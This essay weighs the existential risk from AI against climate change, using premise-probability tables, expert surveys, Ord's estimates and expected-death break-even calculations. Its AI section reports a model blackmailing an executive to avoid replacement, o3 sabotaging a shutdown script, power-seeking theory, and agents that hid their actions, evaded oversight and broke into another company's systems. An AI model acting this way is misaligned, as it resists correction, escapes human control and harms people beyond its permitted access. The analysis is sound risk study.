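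Goals can diverge because developers train a system by rewarding something they can measure, as the hospital program's designers did with medical costs. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives some small examples. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when it was later surrounded by keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The second agent's reward had been correct, but it had learned the wrong goal.

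In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes how correction could fail gradually or suddenly. In the gradual case, offices, governments and universities hand more and more of their work to machines, and people lose the skills they would need to take it back. In the sudden case, powerful systems treat people as a threat and kill them. His examples include machines that block the sun's radiation for a few days or remove the oxygen from the air. He offers no evidence that either is possible, and the examples make the argument seem weaker than it is. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over these fears, admitted that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. People who make the argument usually reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict the moves.

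Another reply is that people could deter dangerous AI, as nuclear powers deter each other. *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical exchange on the subject, includes the objection that deterrence works only between parties with roughly comparable power, which people and a superintelligent system would not have.

The conclusion is true only if all five premises are, so its probability is the product of theirs. Each premise's probability must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. The figures below are invented to show how much the result depends on these estimates.

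| Premise | Sceptic | Middle view | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable systems soon | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| They pursue goals | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Their goals diverge from ours | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Correction fails | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| The result is catastrophic | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| **All five** | **0.17%** | **5.4%** | **40%** |

The pessimist's total is about 240 times the sceptic's, although the two never differ by more than a factor of seven on any one premise. Halving any of the five probabilities halves the total, so two people who disagree moderately about several premises can reach very different estimates of the danger.

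The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this calculation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He assigned probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% to six premises about the period up to 2070, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. A known weakness of this method is that people hesitate to put any step near 100%, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the result. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes that people cause with AI on purpose.

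### What do experts believe?

The best-known survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023 the organisers contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 15% of them (2,778 people) replied. Respondents to one question estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was about 16% because some people gave very high figures.

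The organisers asked a different random group about the same outcome, but only if it was caused by human inability to control AI. The median rose to 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so at least one of the two medians is misleading. Wording affected the forecasts of timing even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date moved to 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation. The survey shows that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, but the 5% figure is not a measurement of the risk.

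The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts whether advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80%. Others thought it was low and the evidence very weak, and some said too little is known to estimate it. Fifty people selected by a newspaper can't represent the whole field, but they would be unlikely to disagree this widely if the evidence clearly supported one number.

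Well-known individuals disagree just as much. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, while Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, says there is "zero chance" that AI will end the world by 2030. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, which is a reason to discount his confidence. People often accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful. The newsletter Big Technology rejects this, because the warnings invite pauses and regulation that would hurt the companies badly. But its writer also thinks the risk cannot be quantified at all, and that adding a percentage to a guess only makes it look mathematical.

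Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, led more than 100 other experts in writing the International AI Safety Report 2026, the nearest thing to an official assessment, which came out in February. They concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, systems would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. In July, OpenAI's agents hid some of their actions, evaded oversight for several days and got into another company's systems. They did not do any of this well enough to escape human control, so the conclusion still holds, but with a smaller margin than in February.

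### Would a capable system seek power?

Many people expect correction to fail because of instrumental convergence. Power helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Thorstad agrees that power is useful for many goals but argues that this doesn't mean AI would take it from humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. For the argument to work, AI systems would have to want so much power that people permanently lost theirs, and care so little about people's loss that they accepted it. A system could have the wrong goals, such as valuing green tea slightly too much, without being a danger to anyone.

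Thorstad adds that the bucket and keys examples come from very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean far better. He told the model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

He then turns to an attempt to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) modelled an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. They defined the power of a state s as

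Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values future rewards. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. An agent therefore has more power when it is in a better position to achieve whatever its goals turn out to be. Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options usually have more power.

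Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can settle in either of two states. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to shutdown and the two room states in six ways. In four of them, the highest reward is in the room, so an agent that cares enough about the future will avoid shutdown. If the room had 99 states, 99% of the reward assignments would favour entering it. Turner and colleagues inferred that most agents would stop people from deactivating them if they could, and conjectured that these agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

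Thorstad replies that this is a fact about counting and has little bearing on what any real system will do. Suppose the designers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same count, most agents would enter Dreamland, so adding it would be an easy way to make AI safe. If a clever agent would avoid Dreamland because counting sheep forever is much like being off, then the number of states doesn't matter, and the original argument fails too. An agent also acts on the rewards it actually has, regardless of what it would do if they were shuffled.

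His criticism of the theorem is convincing, and Turner himself has since warned against applying it to the systems companies actually train. But Turner still thinks advanced AI is dangerous. In NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), he puts the chance that it causes extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation at about one in three, an estimate he says is intuitive and doesn't come from a formal model.

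Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is much weaker evidence, because a system can give the right moral answer and still do the wrong thing. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave models control of an invented company's email account, which contained messages revealing that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and several models noted in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical before going ahead. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, so the 96% figure does not indicate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

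Russell goes further, telling NDTV that AI systems have a very strong instinct for self-preservation and that researchers have observed and partly measured it. The experiments don't support the word "instinct". In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 with instructions to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the test with instructions that clearly put shutdown ahead of finishing the task, and the sabotage disappeared. The model seems to have been trying to finish its work. That is reassuring about today's models, but instrumental convergence predicts that a system will resist shutdown in order to finish a task.

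### How close are such systems?

Hattiangadi and colleagues reject the argument's first premise. They write that any rational estimate of the probability of an AI apocalypse should be "minuscule", because there is no evidence that companies will soon achieve artificial general intelligence. They mainly criticize a paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. As Hattiangadi and colleagues describe it, the paper predicts that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028, after which each generation of systems would quickly build a better one.

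They reply that progress depends on many things, including hardware, data and the design of models and their training, and that any of these could hold up the rest. Progress might also need a new discovery in cognitive science. They also ask why the machines people build would know how to build a machine more intelligent than people, if people don't know how themselves.

There is some evidence for such bottlenecks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. By contrast, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and people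 still supervised the work.

Other sceptics are more cautious. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that companies are not very close to building systems that could threaten humanity, but concedes that most of the industry disagrees and that someone will eventually have to deal with the risk. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Broad and Metz interviewed, says "we are very far away" and that he worries much more about an escaped virus than an escaped AI.

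These are good reasons to doubt that such systems will arrive by 2028, but they don't make the danger minuscule. If nobody knows what it takes to build them, we can't be nearly certain that it won't happen soon. People have also built machines that surpass them without knowing in advance how the machines would do it. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have beaten him themselves. Lowering the first premise in the table's middle column from 80% to 10% still leaves a total of about 0.7%, or 1 in 150. The total is minuscule only if a person is close to certain that at least one premise is false, or fairly doubtful about all of them.

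Hattiangadi and colleagues also object to the claim that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had "gone rogue". They argue that language models have no intentions and that the agents were reward hacking, which means performing a task in a way its designers did not intend. They say even robot vacuum cleaners do this, and they hold OpenAI fully responsible. They are right about OpenAI's responsibility, but the argument for loss of control doesn't depend on machines having intentions or a sense of guilt. Reward hacking is one way a system's goals diverge from its designers', and it matters more in a system that can break into companies than in a vacuum cleaner. OpenAI's carelessness is also a reason to expect that correction will sometimes fail.

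They apply a looser standard to the climate. They call climate change an existential risk and fear that AI's electricity use will make it worse, but they don't set out the steps by which warming would cause extinction or permanent collapse. Even Toby Ord's relatively high estimate of that risk is only about 1 in 1,000.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) compares predictions of doom with the record of 2023 to 2025 and finds no sign of an intelligence explosion, superintelligence or lethal misalignment. The attack on Hugging Face came later but involved none of the three, so the finding largely holds. It offers limited reassurance, however, because most versions of the argument for AI doom predict that these things will appear only when systems are much more capable, and perhaps too late for anyone to respond.

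### Are smaller crises the bigger problem?

In GZERO Media's *The AI risks being ignored* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that people should worry less about p(doom), the probability that AI will end civilisation, and more about what he calls p(crisis). By this he means the near certainty that AI will soon contribute to dangerous events such as ransomware attacks, biological weapons and disrupted markets. He says some of this is already happening on a small scale. He leaves open whether AI could end civilisation.

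The evidence for Bremmer's crises is better, and governments can learn from each one, which they could not do after an extinction. But his comparison leaves out the size of the harm. A ransomware attack on one hospital and an engineered pandemic would both count as crises, so even a probability near 100% is little help in estimating the damage. Suppose a crisis were certain and would kill 10,000 people. A 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction would mean about eight million expected deaths. Judged by expected deaths, Bremmer's ranking would hold in this example only if the chance of extinction were below about 1 in 800,000, and nobody has evidence precise enough to show that it is.

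Governments could take some measures without settling the question. Turner wants independent auditors to have real access to the most advanced systems, and companies to be legally required to report incidents in which they may have lost control. Both measures would have been useful in July 2026, when OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were probably behind it.

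## How do people who rate both risks rank them?

People who estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe tend to rank AI far above climate change, while those who rate the damage they expect over the next ten years tend to put climate change first. Few people have compared the two risks in either way, because most who fear one pay little attention to the other. Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, describes two groups of scientifically literate people, one alarmed by warming and the other by AI, with hardly any members in common. He finds their lack of contact very peculiar and doesn't try to explain it.

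### Toby Ord's estimates

The best-known comparison is in *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Pandemics came in between, at 1 in 30. His total for all causes was 1 in 6, so AI makes up about 60% of his estimated total risk and climate change about 0.6%.

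These are one man's best guesses, and Ord warned in the book that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If his estimate for AI were three times too high and his estimate for climate change three times too low, the risk from AI would still be 11 times as large. With the opposite errors, it would be 900 times as large.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that rough estimates are good enough for comparing such risks because the risks differ by several factors of ten. This works if the estimates are accurate to within about a factor of ten, which is doubtful for AI. A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the premises in the argument for loss of control can get a total below 0.2%, less than twice Ord's figure for climate change. McAleese also notes that Ord's 10% estimate for AI assumes that people will work hard on making AI safe.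 McAleese's own guess for superintelligent AI built in 2022, when much less of that work had been done, was 50%.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen. He thought the world had clearly left the worst of the standard emissions scenarios and was heading for somewhere between the two lowest. The IPCC had also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. People reduced the risk by emitting less than they otherwise would have, whereas the sensitivity research only showed that the risk had been lower all along.

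He offered no update on how much damage a given amount of warming does. In the comments on the forum version of *The Precipice Revisited*, a reader objected that the IPCC now expects several kinds of serious damage at lower temperatures than before, in some cases about a degree lower. Another commenter agreed that this seemed a serious reason for more pessimism. The first reader still expected the narrower range of warming to matter more, but had not done the calculation. That seems right for existential risk, most of which comes from extreme warming, but it is less clear for the number of people harmed by warming.

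Ord found no clear direction in how AI risk had changed. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were agents that learned to win games by trial and error, with no information about human values. Language models had since replaced them. These were trained on an enormous amount of text about human values and were not inherently agents, although he expected people to make agents out of them. He thought the race between big technology companies had increased the risk, while new interest from governments had reduced it. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much.

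Broad and Metz cited these judgements in September 2026 as coming from a recent blog post, but the judgements match the 2024 talk. Ord therefore made them before companies had widely deployed capable agents, and more than two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In his latest and more general remark, later that month, he told Harlan that he thinks AI is a greater risk than climate change among the things that could end humanity. That is consistent with the book, but it leaves open which of the two will do more harm if humanity survives both.

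### RAND and the World Economic Forum

In 2022 the United States Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. RAND (2024) carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, the federal disaster agency. The assessment covered six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Its standard for a catastrophic threat was much lower than Ord's. According to AEI's *Global Existential Risks*, a threat qualified if it might cause significant harm to human civilisation or destroy critical infrastructure.

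The researchers concluded, according to RAND's newsletter, that global catastrophic risk had been growing and would probably keep growing in the next decade, except for the risk from supervolcanoes and asteroids. They did not give a probability for AI that could be compared with one for climate change. Comparing the two risks is difficult partly because the researchers considered AI largely as something that could contribute to a nuclear war, a pandemic or environmental damage. If someone used AI to design a virus, the deaths would belong under both AI and pandemics, so a ranking would depend on where the researchers counted them.

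For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and civil society in August and September 2025. They rated the likely severity of 33 risks over two years and over ten years on a scale from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranked the risks by average score. Over two years, extreme weather ranked 4th and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th. Over ten years, extreme weather ranked 1st, biodiversity loss 2nd, critical changes to Earth systems 3rd and AI 5th.

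CNN's *The people paid to spot risks see high chance of ‘global catastrophe’* reported that extreme weather also ranked first over ten years in the 2024 edition. But the result depends partly on how the Forum divides risks into categories. Misinformation came 2nd over two years and 4th over ten, and cyber insecurity came 6th and 8th. AI already contributes to both, so a respondent worried about cloned voices or automated hacking could rate those risks highly without giving AI itself a high score. Warming also appears under more than one category.

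Other well-known assessments cover both problems without ranking them. According to Future of Life Institute's *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, the closest ever, because of the combined risk from nuclear weapons, climate change, AI and biological threats. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has separate chapters on climate change and AI, but the AI chapter is only about military decisions.

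### Forecasters and the public

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 could have provided the best comparison, but its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, asked about catastrophes caused by AI and not by climate change. Over several months, 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and 80 experts made forecasts, argued with one another and revised their numbers. They estimated the chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the chance that it would cause extinction, defined as reducing the population below 5,000. They answered the same questions about nuclear war, natural and engineered diseases, and natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. They also forecast the progress of climate technology.

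The superforecasters' median for AI was 2.1% for a catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, figures that The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) repeats. The experts' medians were 12% and 3%. For a catastrophe from any cause, the superforecasters' median was about 9%. Subtracting the named causes from this total wouldn't give the climate risk, because medians don't add up that way and the remainder would include everything else the organisers left out.

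*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5%. This article also gives no separate figure for climate change.

Pollsters rarely ask the public about both risks in the same way. In April 2023 YouGov asked American adults how concerned they were that each of several things would end the human race. 52% were very or somewhat concerned about climate change, 46% about AI, and 66% about nuclear weapons. When YouGov asked about AI again in June 2025, the figure was 43%. A Pew Research Center survey in 25 countries that year found that a median of 67% considered climate change a major threat to their country, but its list of threats did not include AI. All these polls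 predate the incidents and resignations of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what people think now.

| Exercise | Who gave the ratings | Time span | What they rated | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | 100 years | Chance of existential catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters | To 2100 | Chance of human extinction | Not asked | 0.38% |
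| YouGov, 2023 | American adults | None given | Concern that it will end the human race | 52% | 46% |
| RAND, 2024 | Policy researchers | 30 years | Serious harm to civilisation, or extinction | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Over 1,300 experts and leaders | 2 years | Severity, ranked among 33 risks | 4th (extreme weather) | 30th |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | The same people | 10 years | Severity, ranked among 33 risks | 1st (extreme weather) | 5th |

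### Why do the rankings differ?

Ord and the Forum's respondents were rating different outcomes. Ord counts only permanent ruin, so a century of deadly heatwaves adds nothing to his figure for climate change unless it leads to such ruin. The Forum's scale stops at 7, so a respondent who thinks AI might kill everyone cannot give it a much higher score than one who expects it to cause a deep recession. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is possible but unlikely might reasonably choose a middling number, and the average would then not show that anyone considered extinction possible.

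Expected deaths put both kinds of harm on one scale. Bressler's model of deaths from temperature gives very roughly 24 million by 2100 on today's path. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by AI, multiplied by eight billion people, gives about 30 million. Both numbers are too uncertain for that difference to matter. With a 10% chance of extinction, the expected deaths from AI would be 800 million, more than thirty times the climate figure. (Ord's 10% also includes catastrophes that some people survive.) This comparison isn't a ranking, because it combines two unrelated methods and leaves out climate deaths from famine and war and all smaller AI disasters. But it does show that counting extinction puts AI far ahead only for people who think its probability is well above the superforecasters' estimate.

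The time span matters much more for AI than for climate change. The same respondents ranked AI 25 places higher when they looked ten years ahead instead of two. Extreme weather kills people every year, so even a short forecast includes it. The danger from superintelligent AI would come mostly in a burst when somebody first builds it, which McAleese calls a "step risk". If that happens in year five, a two-year forecast misses it. A new engineer has perhaps forty years of work ahead of her, so neither of the Forum's periods covers her career. RAND's thirty years comes closest, but it is the one assessment without comparable numbers.

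The ranking also depends on who is asked. Few of the Forum's respondents work on AI. In the forecasting tournament, the experts thought extinction by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Specialists know more about the technology, but people who already fear it are also more likely to become specialists in its dangers. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, was at Oxford when many of these ideas took shape there. He told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers fit every event into a story they have been telling for over a decade. This is a fair warning about Ord, who belongs to that Oxford circle, but it isn't evidence that the story is false. People who have spent decades on climate change could have the same habit.

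The public may be reacting to how unfamiliar a risk is rather than how probable it is. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". People drive more often than they fly, so they think of flying as dangerous when driving is worse. He added that people are very concerned about AI because they don't understand it or feel in control of it. Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told Harlan that people come to regard things that happen gradually as normal.

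Both effects would lead people to overrate AI relative to climate change. Yet in YouGov's poll slightly more Americans worried about climate change, so novelty can't be the main influence on their answers. AI may still have been too unfamiliar in early 2023 for many of them to have thought about it, or decades of climate news may have had more effect. Also, in Hammitt's example, we know from accident statistics that people are wrong to fear planes more than cars. We have no such statistics for AI that is more capable than people, so we can't conclude that fear of it is exaggerated just because the fear is new.

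### Probabilities from models and from judgement

A climate scientist can derive a probability of extreme warming from physics and observations. Suppose carbon dioxide eventually settles at 600 parts per million. By the formula for climate sensitivity given earlier, the Earth would then warm by more than 5°C only if the sensitivity is above about 4.5°C. When Ord wrote his book, the IPCC's range implied about a 1 in 6 chance of a sensitivity that high. The IPCC now gives about 1 in 6 for a sensitivity above 4°C and 1 in 20 for one above 5°C, so the chance that it exceeds 4.5°C is roughly 1 in 10. Evidence about clouds, past climates and recent warming lowered this estimate, and other scientists can check each piece of that evidence. Some judgement remains, because the IPCC had to decide how much weight to give each line of evidence.

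Physics can occasionally settle a question about extinction. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how scientists on the American atomic bomb project feared in 1942 that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the nuclear reactions could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that they could not. The article calls for the same rigor about AI. But Bethe and his colleagues knew which reactions to study and had equations for them. Nobody has an equation that predicts an AI system's goals from its training, so people have to use judgment to estimate the probability that AI will cause extinction.

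Probabilities based on judgment can still be reliable. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events and about ten of them happen, her estimates are well calibrated. Harford explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters testable by giving each prediction an objective measure and a deadline. But if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to check the forecast. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who gives a figure of his own, says that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

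Researchers can test forecasts of smaller events instead. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook includes predictions of losses as small as a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and a forecaster who gets those badly wrong deserves less trust about the rest. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is some reason to suspect that their figures for AI risk are also too low, but not a strong one, because a system can be excellent at mathematics and still be safe.

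Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, draws a broader conclusion in The Irish Times. She thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the pessimists, but that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", so we can learn little about the world from them. A separate group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, over ten times the superforecasters' estimate for a milder catastrophe by 2100. Her argument is a good reason not to treat any of these numbers as measurements, but it isn't a reason to prefer a low number to a high one.

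The same objection applies to part of the climate estimate. Breakthrough Journal advises readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind any precise-looking probability of catastrophe. Physics supports only the step from emissions to warming in Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate. He has no more data on whether warming would lead to permanent collapse than on what goals a superintelligent machine would have. Someone who refuses to use probabilities based on judgment would therefore have to give up both of his numbers, but would still have good projections of warming and no equivalent for AI.

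## Should harm already under way come before a possible catastrophe?

Many people put climate change first because it is already killing people, while a catastrophe caused by AI may never happen. The usual reply is that a small chance of killing everyone can outweigh millions of near-certain deaths. Whether that reply works depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how far anyone should act on a rough guess at its probability, whether people who don't exist yet count, and how soon advanced AI arrives.

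### The case for climate first

In September 2026 Leah Stokes, who teaches environmental policy in Santa Barbara, complained in an article that AI was taking up all our attention. Harlan reports that she thinks climate change is the more concrete danger, and that she cited that summer's deadly heatwaves in Europe and the glacier collapse in Nepal. She argued that the existential threat from climate change isn't hypothetical, because it is killing people now, and that many have found it convenient to forget how urgent it is.

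Prideaux (2026), in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, describes the same contrast at a monthly gathering of people she knows. A few were worried about contacts in Nepal who weren't answering their calls. Others huddled around a phone showing a claim that AI had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade.

The evidence on heat supports Stokes. Phenomenal World (2026) cites an early estimate that heat killed 20,000 people in Europe in the last week of June 2026, and puts the toll at almost 48,000 for the summer of 2023 and more than 60,000 for 2022. These are statistical estimates, typically several hundred times higher than recorded cases. Some of these people would have died in a cooler climate too. Researchers at Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimated that climate change caused roughly two-thirds of the heat deaths in 854 European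 cities in the summer of 2025, or about 16,500 of 24,400.

The cause of a single disaster is harder to establish. In Nepal, according to The New Republic, a rockslide on the peak of Langtang Lirung brought down a glacier. Thawing permafrost can loosen rock, but this slope might also have failed in a cooler world. India Today NE's *The Machine That Heats the World It Promises to Save* describes the floods of July 2026 in Assam, in north-eastern India, which killed more than a hundred people and displaced about 700,000. The rain was extraordinary, but a researcher there called the flood "purely human-made" because people had cleared forests and mined the hills and riverbeds.

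Stokes's case is stronger because many of the people harmed by warming did little to cause it. Nepal has about 0.4% of the world's people but emits about 0.1% of its greenhouse gases. Bressler estimates that 3.5 Americans emit enough carbon dioxide in their lifetimes to cause one death, compared with about 146 Nigerians. The countries most exposed to warming have long treated this imbalance as a matter of justice. According to India Today NE, the Paris Agreement includes the 1.5°C limit because small island states and other vulnerable countries fought for it.

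This unfairness could affect the ranking by giving more weight to the deaths of people who were already poor. It could also create a duty separate from the ranking. A driver who knocks over a cyclist owes her more than a bystander does, and people who grew rich by burning coal and oil may likewise owe more to farmers in Assam. An engineer in a rich country could accept that duty even if she thought AI was the bigger danger.

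But AI companies also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. The Los Angeles Times reports that Jacob Coxon accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". If he is right, a villager in Nepal faces the same chance of extinction as a programmer in San Francisco, with much less to gain. AI also does harm now. Lennard (2026) objects in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. A person who cares most about present injustice could therefore work on AI, though probably not on loss of control.

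The fact that climate change is already killing people doesn't by itself give climate work priority, because cutting emissions now will mostly save people later this century, and those deaths are forecasts, as deaths from AI are. Today's deaths are very good evidence for the climate forecasts, which is a reason to trust them more than forecasts about AI. Adaptation is the exception, because it can protect people from harm already under way, as when someone installs cooling in a hospital before next summer.

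Stokes also uses "existential" more loosely than people who study existential risk. Deaths in a heatwave don't show that warming could end humanity. In Gizmodo, Kennedy Mbeva of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk treats such visible effects as catastrophic rather than existential risk. *Existential Change*, a book chapter, argues that asking whether climate change is an existential risk is misguided, because the answer is a likelihood rather than a yes or no.

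### How likely would extinction have to be?

The people who put AI first usually reply with expected values. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 82 million expected deaths. That nearly equals the 83 million deaths that Bressler's model gives for warming of 4.1°C by 2100. On his cooler path, which stops at 2.4°C, the total is 9 million, and a 0.11% chance of extinction is enough to match it. If D is the number of climate deaths, the break-even probability is

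p = D / 8.2 billion

Anyone who thinks extinction by AI is more likely than p should expect AI to kill more people than warming does.

The break-even probability is higher if the catastrophe leaves survivors. Bill Gates thinks it would be "pretty hard" for AI to kill everyone, and his best guess, according to McKibben, is a billion deaths. For a catastrophe of that size, the break-even probability is about eight times as high as for extinction.

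| Warming by 2100 | Climate deaths by 2100 | Break-even chance, if AI kills everyone | Break-even chance, if AI kills one billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4°C | 9 million | 0.11% | 0.9% |
| About 2.75°C (rough interpolation) | 24 million | 0.29% | 2.4% |
| 4.1°C | 83 million | 1.0% | 8.3% |

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is far above all of these. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton has called it "not unreasonable". Ball thinks the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity, and that people should challenge that story. That is a reason to distrust an estimate from Hubinger, who works at Anthropic. But even if his estimate were thirty times too high, the expected deaths from AI would still be about equal to those from warming on today's path.

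His estimate also covers only ten years. The World Health Organization's figure of 250,000 additional climate deaths a year comes to 2.5 million over a decade, about the same number of expected deaths as a 0.03% chance of human extinction. Comparing the two over a short period weakens the case for prioritising climate change, because most climate deaths come late in the century.

The climate totals could be much too low. Friedman (2026), in *La superinteligencia no es la respuesta al cambio climático*, cites a projection that heat and air pollution could kill up to 30 million people a year by the end of the century. Ten years of deaths at that rate would equal the expected deaths from a 3.7% chance of extinction. The projection isn't a fair replacement for Bressler's figure, since much of the pollution would be harmful even without warming, but it shows that the total depends heavily on which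 deaths are counted.

Counting years of life lost instead of deaths lowers the break-even probability, because people killed by heat are usually elderly and lose fewer years than the average person would lose in an extinction. Giving extra weight to poor victims raises the probability. If each climate death counted three times, the 1% in the last row would become 3%.

These sums compare total harm, but work on either problem can prevent only part of it. Suppose a large new effort could prevent a fifth of the climate deaths but remove only a hundredth of the danger from AI. The chance of extinction would have to be twenty times as high for the two efforts to save the same number of people.

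McKibben wants AI shut down because he thinks anything that realistically threatens billions of deaths is unconscionable. He doesn't base this on such a calculation. His rule is about what nobody may do to others, so a company would have to stop, but an engineer couldn't use the rule to choose which problem to work on.

### Should a small, uncertain probability decide?

Maximizing expected value can lead to strange choices when probabilities are tiny. Suppose a stranger promises to save a trillion lives by magic if you hand over your wallet. Even if you think there is only a one-in-a-billion chance he is telling the truth, paying him has an expected value of a thousand lives, and he can make up for any lower probability by promising to save more. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Critics of AI safety sometimes say its supporters have fallen for the same trick.

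One way to avoid the trick is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring anything below 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. All the break-even probabilities in the table are well above that. Someone who dismisses AI risk on these grounds has to think extinction is extremely unlikely, as Hattiangadi and colleagues do when they call the claims of an imminent apocalypse spurious. Most published estimates of the probability are too high to ignore under such a rule.

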